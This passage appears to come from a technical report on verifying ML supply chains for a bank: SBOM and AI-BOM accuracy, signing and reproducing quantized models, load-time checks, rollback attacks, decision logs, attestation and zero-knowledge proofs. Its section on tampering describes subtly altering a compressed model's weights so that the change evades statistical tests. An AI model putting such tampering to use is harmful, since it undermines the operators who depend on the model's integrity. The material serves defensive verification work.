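Different tools also give different results for the same project. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) compared six tools on 3,287 projects. On average, the results of two tools matched for only 8 to 13 percent of packages, depending on the language. A year later the figure was 7 to 9 percent. The comparison required names, versions and identifiers to match closely, so some of the mismatches may be the same package described differently.

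Updating a tool can also change its results. On average, a tool's new version agreed with its old version on only about half of the packages. If the example bank updated its tool in June, dozens of libraries might appear in or vanish from the bill of materials even though nobody had changed the model. The bank should record the tool's version, as both sets of minimum elements recommend, and run the old and new versions side by side for one release.

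The error rates depend heavily on what researchers count as the right answer. Microsoft's tool found 66.4 percent of Python packages in one study but 24.4 percent in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, which used different projects and a hand-checked list of packages. The exact percentages are rough, but both studies found that the tools missed many packages. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) describes other ways to establish the right answer, including checking which packages the code imports and building artificial projects with known contents.

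### Making the lists more accurate

Lock files are a better starting point because they give exact versions and include indirect dependencies. Zhou and colleagues found that Syft and Trivy produced identical, complete lists from lock files in projects in four languages, including Python. In one case study, a Python project's ordinary requirements file named 15 packages, but both tools found only the five with exact versions. After the researchers made a lock file, the tools found all 32 direct and indirect dependencies.

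The accuracy score of 100 percent shows only that the tools can copy a lock file correctly, because the SBOMs were checked against the same lock files they were generated from. The score does not measure whether the SBOMs match what is on the server. If an attacker added a package to the bank's container image after the installer had finished, the lock file would not list it, and neither would the SBOM.

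Bisi recommends making the SBOM from the finished image instead. The example bank could make both SBOMs and compare them. A package in the image but not in the lock file might be a harmless part of the operating system or something nobody approved.

CISA is more optimistic about the current tools, arguing that SBOMs have improved so much since 2021 that recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate". It also wants recipients to be able to conclude that a new flaw does not affect them if the faulty component is not on the list. The studies do not support that conclusion for Python software in general. If a list omits a third of the packages, not finding TreeFast on it is weak evidence that the software does not contain TreeFast.

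A careful vendor that builds from lock files may do much better than the open-source projects in these studies. The bank can test this by scanning the vendor's image with its own tool and asking the vendor about any differences between the scan and the bill of materials.

### How complete are AI-BOMs?

Information about models and datasets is usually harder to find than a list of libraries. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AI bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a free OWASP generator that reads each model's page and files and scores the result out of 100.

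The average score was 54, and no model scored above 69. Even these scores are generous. Every model received 20 points for basic fields such as the name of the format and the document's serial number, which reveal nothing about the model. The more useful fields were often empty:

| Information | Share of AI-BOMs that had it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Any training dataset | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
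| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

Nearly every AI-BOM had text in its description field, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholder text. A bank that checked only whether the field was filled in would have accepted almost all of them.

The generator may have caused some of the gaps. Seven fields about the model, including its intended use and performance metrics, were empty in all 97,940 files. It is hard to believe that no publisher had described either. Some of the empty fields have SPDX names although the generator writes CycloneDX, which suggests that it collects or labels the information incorrectly. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limits may affect which fields appear.

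They also checked only whether information was present, so a false statement about the training data would have counted as complete. Their results do not cover private models such as the vendor's name-matching product, which might be better or worse documented.

### Do inventories stop attacks?

Critics argue that SBOMs have done little to prevent supply-chain attacks. Bisi summarises several reasons given by Javier Martinez of the security company Sysdig. The tools are awkward to connect, SBOMs from suppliers are not always trustworthy, and a scan for known flaws soon goes out of date. An SBOM also cannot reveal malicious code from a trusted insider, such as the backdoor a maintainer hid in the compression software XZ Utils in 2024.

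The attacks on LiteLLM in 2026 support the critics. An accurate SBOM would have listed the malicious version with the correct digest, and a scanner would have found no warning about it until somebody discovered the malware. Attackers could also manipulate an SBOM's contents by exploiting how some tools read project files, according to *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier research.

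Supporters reply that an inventory is mainly useful after somebody discovers an attack. CISA states that organizations with SBOMs can respond significantly faster to a new vulnerability, but it gives no figures. The claim is plausible for a bank with hundreds of applications, because searching one database for a version number takes less time than asking every team. But the search depends on correct version numbers, and in the Python tests even the best tool recorded the wrong version for about 30 percent of the packages it found.

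The inventory must also cover machines used to write code. FutureSearch received the March malware through a code editor plug-in, and a bill of materials for its products might not have included the affected machine. Bisi adds that many organizations leave their SBOMs in storage that nobody searches. He recommends keeping one copy with each container image, so software can check it before deployment, and another in a searchable inventory for use during incidents.

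Inventories could also help a bank choose its suppliers. On Hugging Face, 65 percent of models with a linked research paper named a training dataset, compared with 35 percent of the others, so asking for this information would help distinguish between publishers. But a bank that required a named dataset would rule out about six in ten of the models that Erfan and colleagues examined, and a model that met the requirement could still perform poorly.

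Whether a vendor meets strict SBOM requirements may also depend more on its tools than on its care. None of the SBOMs that Bhuiyan and colleagues obtained from GitHub met even the 2021 minimum elements, because GitHub's tool left out the name of each package's supplier. A vendor could fix that by changing tools, without making its product any safer.

The example bank would learn more by testing the vendor before signing the contract. It could pick a common library and ask which versions of the name-matching model contain it, whether the model uses it, and how the vendor knows. A vendor with a working inventory should be able to answer within a day.

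## Is the model that runs the model that was signed?

The example bank signs the files in its model registry, but scoring happens outside the registry. Before a model scores a payment, the bank's software may convert the model to another format, compress it, copy it to a server, and combine it with specific libraries, a threshold and a watchlist. Any of these steps can go wrong while the signature on the original files stays valid.

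| Step | How the running model can differ from the signed one | Where it matters most at the example bank |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | A new file format leads to slightly different scores | Alert-scoring model |
| Compression | Somebody replaces the weights with smaller approximations | Language model |
| Caching | A server reuses an old or altered local copy | All three models |
| Loading | Different libraries run the same file | Alert-scoring model |
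| Configuration | The feature code, data feed, threshold or watchlist changes | Alert-scoring and name-matching models |
| Rollback | Somebody restores an old version with a valid signature | All three models and the watchlists |

### Converting the scoring model

The bank's decision trees are in a JSON file. An engineer might convert them to ONNX, a format that many programs can run. In *KONTOGRAPH*, Abolfadl (2026) did this with a gradient-boosted money-laundering model and compared the two versions on 303,129 simulated payments. The average score changed by less than one ten-millionth, but the number of alerts rose 12 percent, from 6,458 to 7,232.

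The ONNX version added up the trees' outputs in 32-bit arithmetic instead of the original library's more precise 64-bit arithmetic. The rounding raised the scores of 774 payments above the alert threshold, which was very low, about 0.0004. This test produced only extra alerts, but a different conversion could just as well remove some. The effect could be much smaller at the example bank, where fewer customers may have scores close to the threshold of 8 out of 10.

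Abolfadl recommends treating a converted model as new until someone has compared its decisions with the original's at the threshold in use. The bank can compare last month's alerts from both versions, as it would after a library upgrade. If the result is acceptable, the bank should sign the converted file and record the original as its parent in the lineage graph.

Even a more accurate program can cause this problem. *TreeWalker* (2026) presents software for running tree models that adds XGBoost's outputs in 64-bit arithmetic instead of 32-bit. Its totals were closer to the exact answer than XGBoost's own on all 117,096 rows checked. A bank that validated its model and chose its threshold using XGBoost's scores would still need to test the model on the new software.

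File formats can also leave out information. *Enabling stable preservation of ML algorithms in high-energy physics with petrifyML* (2025) describes a format for tree models that does not record whether to turn the raw score into a probability. If the bank's converter got this wrong, the trees would be correct but every score would be on the wrong scale. Exporting a model from scikit-learn, a Python library, to ONNX discards any custom code attached to the model, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025).

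### Libraries, feature code and data feeds

A model file can stay the same while the library that runs it changes. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a Python tool that stores the versions of relevant libraries beside a model's digest and compares them with the installed versions before opening the file. In 14 prepared tests, the tool reported the relevant changes and ignored the unrelated ones. Checking took about 3.3 seconds for a one-gigabyte file and 0.03 seconds for a ten-megabyte file.

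A different version number does not prove that the model behaves differently, so by default the tool warns and loads the model anyway. It also tracks only nine packages. The bank would check much more by pinning the digest of the container image, which covers every library in the image.

The feature code is probably a bigger risk for the scoring model. Banks often have one program that computes features from historical data for training and another that computes them from live payments. The bank can sign both, and they may still disagree. Abolfadl's tests found three errors in feature code that had already passed review:

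- Every account appeared to have one earlier payment when it made its first.
- The code confused an account's role as payer with its role as recipient, so a request for outgoing payments could return incoming ones.
- Payments made in the same millisecond counted as earlier payments.

Abolfadl thinks all three would have made the model look better in testing than it was. To find such errors, the tests replaced all payments after a certain moment with different ones and checked that no feature computed before that moment changed. They also ran the same payments through both versions of the code and compared every number. The example bank could do the same before each release.

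Live data may not reach the model. The FCA fined Metro Bank £16.7 million because it had not adequately monitored more than 60 million transactions, worth over £51 billion, between June 2016 and December 2020. Because of an error in the data feed, the bank's automated system missed transactions made on the day an account opened, and any later ones until somebody updated the account record. Metro identified the faulty code in April 2019, almost three years after the system started, while testing an upgrade to another system, according to the FCA's final notice (2024).

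Metro's monitoring software never received the transactions, so signing the software would not have helped. A daily check that the number of transactions monitored matched the number in the bank's accounts might have helped.

### Compressing the language model

Many people save memory on models like the bank's 16-gigabyte language model by using a quantized version, which stores most weights in about four bits instead of 16. GGUF is a popular format for these files, and llama.cpp is the usual program for making them. Often, someone other than the model's maker quantizes it. If IBM signed a Granite model and the bank ran a version that a stranger had quantized, IBM's signature would not cover the file the bank ran.

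The bank could try to repeat the compression and see whether it gets the same file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated how often this is possible. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no GGUF model file. For the other 198, they checked whether the publisher had disclosed:

- the original weights;
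- the version of the compression program;
- any calibration file, which contains statistics about which weights matter most;
- the build environment, such as the compiler and type of processor.

None of the 198 models disclosed everything. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but none had a full record of the build environment. GGUF has no field for that record, so no model could have passed on its file alone. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the models' web pages. The pages for 19 models gave the llama.cpp version, but none named the compiler or processor used.

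This result is about documentation, and some of the files can be recreated despite gaps in it. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight compressed files that a publisher had made from four Qwen models. The publisher disclosed more than most, but the models' pages left out two details, and Liu and Tsai matched one of the eight files using only those pages.

The first was the recipe, meaning the mixture of formats that a label such as "Q4_K_M" stands for. For some models, the publisher had used a different mixture from the program's standard one. Liu and Tsai could copy the formats from the finished file, which lists them.

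The other detail was how the program rounded numbers. A computer can calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, or in two steps and round twice. The results sometimes differ in the last digit, which can lead llama.cpp to choose a different scale for a whole block of weights. In recent releases, the standard version for ARM processors used one step and the version for x86 processors used two.

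With the right recipe and rounding, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an x86 computer. The eighth came from an older release of llama.cpp that adapted to the processor of the computer it was built on, and none of the six configurations tested reproduced it. On an ARM computer, five of the eight matched. Two more differed in only one part, which was numerically the same but stored differently.

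The method also worked for a Granite model. At first, 263 of its 363 parts matched, and all 363 did once Liu and Tsai supplied the recipe. But they could not recreate a calibration file. Although they used the same text and software version as the publisher, none of the 186 sets of statistics matched exactly. Compressing a model with the recreated file changed 141 of its 335 parts. A publisher therefore needs to share the original calibration file and record its digest.

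### A setting that makes the files match

Liu and Tsai also tested a compiler setting that makes llama.cpp always round twice. Without it, an ARM computer and an x86 computer produced different files for three of four compression types, but all four matched once the setting was on.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), rose only from 10.744 to 10.750. This 0.06 percent increase could easily be chance. It was measured on one small model with one type of compression, so perplexity might rise slightly more in other models. The setting was still not the default in September 2026.

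### Why signing the compressed file is not enough

If the publisher signs the compressed file, the signature shows who published it but not what they made it from. A dishonest publisher could download IBM's model, alter it, compress it and sign the result. IBM's signature on the original and the publisher's signature on the compressed file would both be valid, but nothing would connect the two files.

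Liu and Tsai suggest that publishers instead sign a list of everything that went into the compression, including the digest of the original weights. Independent people could then repeat the compression and report in a public log whether they got the same file. This check is necessary because the publisher could also lie in the list. An exact match would rule out tampering during compression, but not an attack hidden in the original weights.

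A simpler option is for the example bank to download the original Granite model, check IBM's signature, compress the model on its own build server and sign the result. It could also skip compression if it has enough memory for a 16-gigabyte model.

None of this affects the bank's scoring model, because the bank does not compress its trees. The bank can check that it is running the image the vendor supplied for the name-matching model, but only the vendor can check how it made that image.

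### Looking for tampering without an exact match

If the bank can't recreate a compressed file exactly, it might still be able to distinguish tampering from harmless rounding differences. In Liu and Tsai's main example, rounding changed 0.22 percent of the weights, usually by very little. Changing a stored value by one step typically altered the weight about 20 times as much as rounding did. A simple statistical test could therefore detect random tampering once it affected between 0.02 and 0.2 percent of the weights, depending on the build environments.

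That still lets an attacker make many changes, since nearly 0.2 percent of a model's 1.1 billion compressed weights is about two million.

An attacker who chose the weights carefully would need to change far fewer. Liu and Tsai made small changes to the numbers that represent a single word, and the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The altered model passed all three of their statistical tests. The same method failed on another prompt. Liu and Tsai did not test summaries of financial transactions, but a similarly small error, such as "incoming" in place of "outgoing", could mislead an analyst.

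### Checking a random sample

Recreating the whole file takes time, so the bank might consider recreating only some of it. GGUF's common formats store weights in blocks of 256. If a model has N blocks, an attacker has altered m of them, and the bank checks k blocks at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is about:

1 − (1 − m/N)^k

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker has altered 100 of them and the bank checks 10,000, it has a 3.6 percent chance of finding an altered one. To raise that chance to 95 percent, it would have to check about 810,000 blocks, or 3 percent of the model. The formula assumes the same block can be picked twice, which makes little difference until the sample is a large part of the model. If the attacker altered only one block, the bank would actually need to check 95 percent of the blocks to have a 95 percent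 chance of finding it.

The bank would also need the original weights for each block and proof that they came from the signed file. With an ordinary digest of the whole file, it can get that proof only by downloading all 14 gigabytes. Liu and Tsai therefore prefer to recreate the whole file whenever possible.

### Checking a model as it loads

Many firms run their software on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across a group of servers. Kubernetes can block containers whose images lack a valid signature. But models are often separate files that a server downloads after this check, so the check does not cover them.

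KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes, has a small program that downloads the model before the model server starts. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes that this program also check the model's digest or signature, since every downloaded byte passes through it. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when the paper appeared in July 2026.

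Kliukovkin measured how much time the digest would add:

| Size of model | Download alone | Digest computed during download | Digest computed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190 seconds | 0.05% longer | 7% longer |
| 140 GB | 37 minutes | Less than 0.1% longer | 53% longer |

The computer can calculate a digest faster than the data arrive, so calculating it as they arrive adds almost no time. Reading a 140-gigabyte file a second time to calculate the digest added about 20 minutes. The 14-gigabyte result is close to what the example bank could expect for its language model. These tests used one server and did not include the time to check a signature.

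Another option is to package the model as a container image, using a standard such as ModelPack (CNCF, 2025). Kubernetes can then check the model before approving the container, and the server can keep a copy for next time. In Kliukovkin's tests, a server that already had a copy of a 140-gigabyte model was ready in 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes when it had to download the model.

*AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a working check of this kind. The check accepts a model only if the request includes the model's digest and the model has both a trusted signature and a signed AI-BOM with an approved licence. In one test, it refused a model signed with the right key because the AI-BOM listed the wrong licence. The example bank could require the validation team's signed approval in the same way. Mikhalev also tries to deploy six unacceptable models every day to check that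 the system refuses each one for the right reason.

All these checks can miss later changes to the local copy. If KServe's model server crashes and restarts by itself, the download program does not run again, so the server loads the existing local copy without a new check, even though another program with access to the same storage might have altered it. The bank can avoid this for its scoring model by having the scoring service read the file into memory, compute the digest of those bytes and load the trees from the same bytes.

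### Old versions with valid signatures

An attacker who restores last year's signed folder, with its threshold of 9, carries out a rollback attack. In Dhekne's tests, an old model with its original records passed every check, as she expected.

Kliukovkin points out that a rule accepting any model signed by a trusted team has this weakness and would also accept a completely different model from the same team. The rule should therefore specify the model's name and version as well as the signer.

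The bank can also number its releases and have each server store the highest number it has received. If that number is 41, the server rejects release 37 of the scoring model even though its signature is genuine. New servers get the highest number from a record that the registry's administrators cannot change.

The attacker might instead keep notice of release 42 from reaching the servers, which is known as a freeze attack. To limit the damage, the bank can publish a signed statement that names the current release and expires after a week. A server raises an alarm if its statement expires before a new one arrives.

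Sometimes the bank itself will need to return to an earlier release. If release 42 is faulty, the bank can sign the files from release 41 again as release 43. The servers will accept them, and the bank will have a record of who made the decision.

Watchlists need to expire much sooner. A sanctions list from last week still has a valid signature but lacks the newest names. If the bank receives a new list every day, its screening software should raise an alarm when the list it is using is more than a day or so old.

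### What to do when a check fails

Kliukovkin's design has two modes. In "enforce" mode, the model server does not start if the check fails for any reason, including a missing signature or a crash in the checking program. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the storage could bypass the check by deleting the signature. In "warn" mode, the server starts and reports the problem. Kliukovkin intends this mode only for firms still introducing signatures and notes that it provides no security guarantee.

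Enforce mode lets an attacker stop new servers from starting by damaging the stored files. Kliukovkin considers this an acceptable tradeoff. A bank may find it harder to accept, because the law requires banks to keep monitoring.

The bank can avoid most of this conflict by keeping its existing servers running until the new ones have passed their checks. A failed check then delays an update but does not interrupt monitoring. It still needs a plan for a power cut or other event that makes every server restart at once, and the plan should differ for each model:

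- **Alert-scoring model.** The bank can load a recent approved release from separate storage. If that fails too, it can apply fixed rules, save the transactions and score them later. A delay of a few hours usually matters little for a model that looks at days of activity.
- **Name-matching model.** The bank may be unable to recover a payment once it has left, so it should hold payments or switch to a simpler matching program with more false alarms. Holding is not always possible. Abolfadl notes that banks in the euro area must complete instant transfers within ten seconds.
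- **Language model.** The bank can switch it off, and analysts can read the transactions themselves.

Many failures will probably be the bank's own mistakes, such as an expired certificate. In those cases, a senior employee could compare the file's digest with a trusted backup and then grant a short exception of the kind Koch proposes. This is much safer than a general option to ignore failed checks, which somebody might forget to turn off.

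The bank should still investigate every failure. An attacker who knew about the backup release might damage the current one to make the bank use the backup. The backup should therefore be recent and have no known serious weakness.

### Linking each alert to a model, threshold and watchlist

When an examiner asks about an old alert, the bank needs to know exactly what produced it. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, found that this information is usually spread across separate logs for the model, the rules, the computer systems and the approvals. None of the more than 25 existing formats he examined covered all four. He proposes a single record for each decision, with more detail for important decisions than for routine ones. He has assessed the design only by comparing it with other formats and published speed tests.

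The example bank's records for two alerts might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Money-laundering alert | Sanctions alert |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 November, 09:14:07 | 12 November, 09:20:31 |
| Model | Release dd095e6c | Vendor's image 5e10fa27 |
| Threshold | 8, version 38f2a6b7 | 85 percent, version 90c3d1ee |
| Watchlist | Not used | List a81c7e35, from 11 November |
| Input | 280 feature values | The payee's name and address |
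| Result | 8.6 | 91 percent match |

The threshold needs its own version because a threshold of 8 chosen for one release does not carry over to another. Recording the watchlist version can show why the bank did not stop a payment. If the bank was using the list from 11 November and the government added the payee on 13 November, the payee was not on the bank's list.

The scoring service should compute the model's digest from the file it loaded. If it copied the digest from a settings file, the record would look correct even after someone swapped the model.

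The bank should also record scores that do not lead to an alert, since these include the scores of missed launderers. It can store the full list of versions once and add the list's 32-byte digest to each score, which would take only 320 megabytes a day for ten million scores. The feature values take more space, but without them the bank might be unable to recompute a score after somebody corrected the payment history.

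If the bank runs the same release on the same inputs and software, the scoring model should give the same score, and a different score would be a good reason to investigate. This check is less reliable for the language model. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's answers can change with the number or type of graphics processors, or with how many requests it handles at once. The bank should therefore save the summary that the analyst saw.

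In Abolfadl's system, each record contains the digest of the one before, so a check can find the first record that somebody altered. But no later record contains the last one's digest, and in tests on a log of 10,000 entries, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) found that this method missed changes to the final entry. An administrator could also rewrite a record and recompute all the digests that follow. As with a private signing log, the bank can make both kinds of tampering much harder to hide by sending the latest digest to an outside party, in this case every few minutes.

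An outside party can then tell if the bank changes a record, but not whether the record was true when it was made. For that, it has to either trust the bank's server to report correctly which model it ran or obtain evidence that does not depend on the bank's word.

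## How can an outsider check which model ran?

An examiner who doubts the bank's records can start by running the model again. Suppose the records attribute a money-laundering alert from 12 November to release dd095e6c. The examiner asks for that release and the 280 feature values stored with the alert, runs the model on a separate computer, and checks whether the score is again 8.6. Supervisors can usually demand such files, and a gradient-boosted model computes a score in a fraction of a second.

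One match proves little, because a different model might give the same customer the same score. A random sample is better evidence. If the bank had secretly used a model that scored 1 percent of customers differently, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch. But if the bank had used the secret model to protect only ten customers in a million, the same 300 checks would have about a 0.3 percent chance. The bank must also have sent digests of its decision log to an outside party beforehand, or it could rewrite the log before the examiner arrives.

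This check requires access to the model and to customers' data, and an outside auditor or a foreign supervisor may have no right to either. The bank has a similar problem with its vendor. At present it runs the name-matching model from a sealed container image, so it can at least check the image's digest. If the vendor moved the model to its own servers, the bank would send each payee's name over the internet and see only the match percentage that came back, and the vendor could replace the model at any time.

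In both cases, whoever runs the model also supplies the evidence about it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and found that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. But Ansari warns that these methods are ready only if the organization running the model cooperates. An assessment of each method should therefore consider what a dishonest bank or vendor could still do.

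### Remote attestation step by step

With remote attestation, the hardware signs the evidence instead of the bank. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe how this works with TDX, an Intel technology that isolates a whole virtual machine from the server's owner. For the bank's scoring model, the steps would be roughly as follows:

1. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine starts, Intel's software computes a digest of its image, which contains the operating system and the scoring program.
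2. **Request.** Whoever asks for the score includes a random number, so that the bank cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
3. **Scoring.** The scoring program loads the model and the customer's features, computes the score, and takes the digests of all three.
4. **Signed report.** The program puts the random number and the digests into a report. The processor adds the image's digest and a code that reveals any later change. A separate Intel program checks this code and signs the report with a key that the bank cannot read.
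5. **Verification.** The examiner checks the signature against Intel's certificates, then compares the digests with those of the approved image, release dd095e6c and the recorded score.

The hardware measures only the image. It cannot identify which file is the model, so the examiner relies on the scoring program to compute the model's digest correctly. A program written to deceive the examiner could load any model and still report the digest of dd095e6c. Intel's key would sign that report too, but the image's digest would be different. An independent reviewer must therefore check the program and confirm that the approved image was built from it. Without that review, the examiner would know only that the bank had run the same program each time.

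An examiner is rarely present when the bank scores a payment, so the bank would need to store the signed reports with its decision log.

Remote attestation can also control who can use a model, through a step called key release. The vendor could encrypt the name-matching model and keep the decryption key in a separate service. When the bank starts the protected machine, the service checks the signed report and sends the key only if the digests are correct. The bank could then run the model without its administrators being able to read it. The bank would still need the vendor to explain what the approved program does.

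### Confidential graphics processors

The bank's language model needs a GPU, and an ordinary GPU sits outside the protected virtual machine. The server's owner could read the model on the GPU or interfere with its answers. Some newer GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, have a confidential mode to prevent this. The GPU and the virtual machine agree on secret keys before they exchange any data, and the GPU signs a report about its own firmware and settings.

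The examiner has to check both reports. If the bank connected an ordinary GPU, the GPU's report would be missing. Chantasantitam and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically, to confirm that their combined protocol works under their assumptions. But their analysis assumes that the virtual machine and the GPU have already paired correctly, so it does not cover later attempts to switch GPUs.

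### Laminator

A signed report can cover training and testing as well as scoring. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built a system that runs each of these jobs in SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. For each job, a short Python script computes the digests of the inputs and outputs. The hardware then signs one of four kinds of statement:

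- the training data have a certain distribution, such as the ratio of men to women;
- this model came from training on these data with these settings;
- this model achieved this accuracy on this test set;
- this model gave this output for this input.

An examiner can combine statements that contain the same model digest. For example, one statement might show that release dd095e6c caught 82 percent of known money mules in a test, and another that the same release gave a customer a score of 8.6. The bank could still have picked an easy test set, so Duddu and colleagues suggest that a trusted organization certify the test data separately.

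Laminator was tested on neural networks, including a small one that predicts people's income from census data. Signing added less than half a percent to the time needed to train this network or measure its accuracy. A single prediction took under a millisecond, but producing a hardware report for it took about 29 milliseconds.

To cover individual predictions with less computing, the protected program creates its own signing key, and the hardware attests to that key once. The program then signs each prediction itself. This added 0.88 milliseconds per prediction, or about two and a half hours for ten million predictions. Computing digests took most of that time, and a service that kept the model in protected memory would not need to recompute the model's digest for each prediction.

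Duddu and colleagues did not test gradient-boosted trees, but the system can attest anything that Python code can compute, so the bank's scoring model should work.

### PAL\*M

Large language models are harder to check because they need GPUs and their training data may not fit in protected memory. When the data doesn't fit, the program reads records from an ordinary disk, usually in random order. If it computed one digest of the whole dataset at the start, an attacker could change a record afterwards, while an ordinary digest computed as the program read the records would depend on their order.

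Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this with a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. The program converts each record and its position in the dataset into a large number and multiplies the numbers together, modulo a large prime:

digest = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n)

The order of multiplication does not matter, so reading record 3 before record 1 gives the same digest. The digest also covers each record's position, so an attacker cannot swap two records unnoticed.

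Hashing takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record, so hashing a million training examples for the bank's scoring model would take about 40 minutes, possibly longer than training the trees. If the whole dataset fits in protected memory, the bank should instead load it there and compute one ordinary digest. In the PAL\*M tests, this took about three seconds for a dataset of roughly 5.5 gigabytes.

The table compares Laminator's results for the small census model with PAL\*M's for Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model with 8 billion weights. The PAL\*M tests that involved a dataset kept it on disk.

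| Task | Time without attestation | Time added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator: train the model | 10.95 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 0.3% |
| Laminator: one prediction, hardware report | 0.75 milliseconds | 29.7 milliseconds | 3,955% |
| Laminator: one prediction, program's own key | 0.75 milliseconds | 0.88 milliseconds | 117% |
| PAL\*M: further training | 258 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 1.4% |
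| PAL\*M: multiple-choice knowledge test | 7.8 minutes | 1 minute | 13% |
| PAL\*M: answer one prompt | 14.5 seconds | 28.8 seconds | 198% |
| PAL\*M: answer 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 29 seconds | 13% |

The PAL\*M paper gives lower percentages for some tasks, including a headline figure of under 11 percent for common operations, because it divides the added time by the new total instead of the original time. The last two rows suggest that nearly all the added time comes from hashing the 15-gigabyte model once. A bank that loaded its language model each morning and used it all day would hardly notice the delay.

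### Attacks on the hardware

An outsider who accepts these reports has to trust Intel and NVIDIA and assume that nobody has extracted the keys that sign the reports. In 2018, an attack called Foreshadow recovered such keys from Intel's SGX using only software. PAL\*M's security claims exclude physical attacks and attempts to infer secrets from signals such as timing.

Physical attacks have become a more serious concern since 2025, when several academic teams showed that they could carry them out with inexpensive equipment. They placed a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory to observe or alter the encrypted data passing through. In some cases they recovered the keys that sign attestation reports, and anyone with such a key can sign a report about a program that never ran.

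The attacker needs physical access to the server, so how much an examiner can trust a report depends on where the server is. If the bank owns the data centre, an examiner who suspects the bank should not rely heavily on a report from its hardware. The report is more convincing if the bank rents the server from a large cloud provider and the bank's staff cannot enter the building. The examiner then has to trust the cloud provider's physical security, but probably has less reason to suspect the provider of hiding the bank's mistakes.

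### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show, without relying on special hardware, that a computation was correct. The bank keeps the model secret but publishes a cryptographic commitment to it. It then proves that the committed model gives a particular score for a particular input.

To do this, software rewrites the model as a long series of additions and multiplications, known as a circuit. Suppose a tiny model has two secret weights, 3 and 2, and the customer's features are 1 and 2. The circuit has three steps:

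3 × 1 = 3

2 × 2 = 4

3 + 4 = 7

The proof convinces the examiner, without revealing the weights, that the bank knows weights that match its commitment and make every step correct. Finding a convincing proof of a false score should be practically impossible if the underlying mathematical assumptions hold.

The scores may still reveal information about the model's weights. If the examiner also learned the score for a customer with different features, they could usually calculate both weights from the two equations. Real models have many more weights, but a bank that published enough scores could still help someone copy its model.

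Comparisons such as "is the account less than 30 days old?" are hard to express as additions and multiplications. Proof systems often handle them with tables of allowed inputs and outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are awkward for these systems because they consist almost entirely of comparisons.

### Proving a credit-risk score

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, a framework for organizing audits that use these proofs. In the paper's example, a financial institution must show an auditor that its credit-risk scores come from an approved model, without disclosing the model.

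The institution turns the model into a circuit and publishes its digest. It also publishes the top digest of a Merkle tree of inputs the regulator has approved. It then sends the auditor a key for checking proofs, followed by a proof that the committed model gave a particular score for one of those inputs.

In a test on a neural network with 7,800 parameters, trained on a public German credit dataset, a proof took 0.74 seconds to make and 0.15 seconds to check. Computing a score without a proof took 6.7 millionths of a second, so making the proof took about 110,000 times as long.

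At that speed, proving ten million scores would take one computer about 85 days. A bank could instead prove a random sample of one score in a thousand, which would take about two hours. The auditor should choose the sample only after the bank has committed to all the scores. As with rerunning the model, a sample could easily miss a change that affects only a few customers.

The circuit also rounds numbers, which can change a score by up to 0.1 percent. The bank should compare the alerts from both versions of the model before it relies on the proofs, as it should after converting a model to another file format.

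Scaramuzza and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem, which they call the deployment integrity gap. The institution could prove that the approved model gives the right scores for the approved inputs while using another model for real customers. They compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars' software behaved differently during emissions tests. To close the gap, they recommend combining the proofs with remote attestation or signed records of what the live service loads and produces.

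### Proving a statistic about many customers

An examiner may care more about how a model treats customers overall than about one score. In *ZK-SR117* (August 2026), Uddin, Orpita and colleagues tested proofs of this kind on real American mortgage applications from 2022. Their model was a logistic regression, a simple formula that estimated the chance of approval from four facts about each application. They wanted to prove the difference between its approval rates for white and nonwhite applicants.

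A single proof could not cover enough people. With 8,192 rows, the result was wrong by about 98 percent because the running totals outgrew the range of numbers the circuit could handle. The researchers split 32,768 rows into 32 groups of 1,024 and proved each group's counts separately. Anyone could add the published counts and calculate the overall difference.

| | Approval-rate difference | Calibration error |
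|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Time per proof | About 4 seconds | About 15 seconds |
| Time to check all 32 | Under 2 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Result from the proofs | 0.06243 | 0.33360 |
| Result for all 102,477 test rows | 0.06532 | 0.33590 |
| Error | 0.00289 | 0.00230 |

Most of the error probably came from using a sample. The proved calibration error, which compares the model's stated probabilities with how often it was right, differed by only 0.00037 from an ordinary calculation on the same rows. A proof can be valid even when the result it proves is bad. Here, the model's probabilities were on average about 33 percentage points away from the share of its predictions that were correct.

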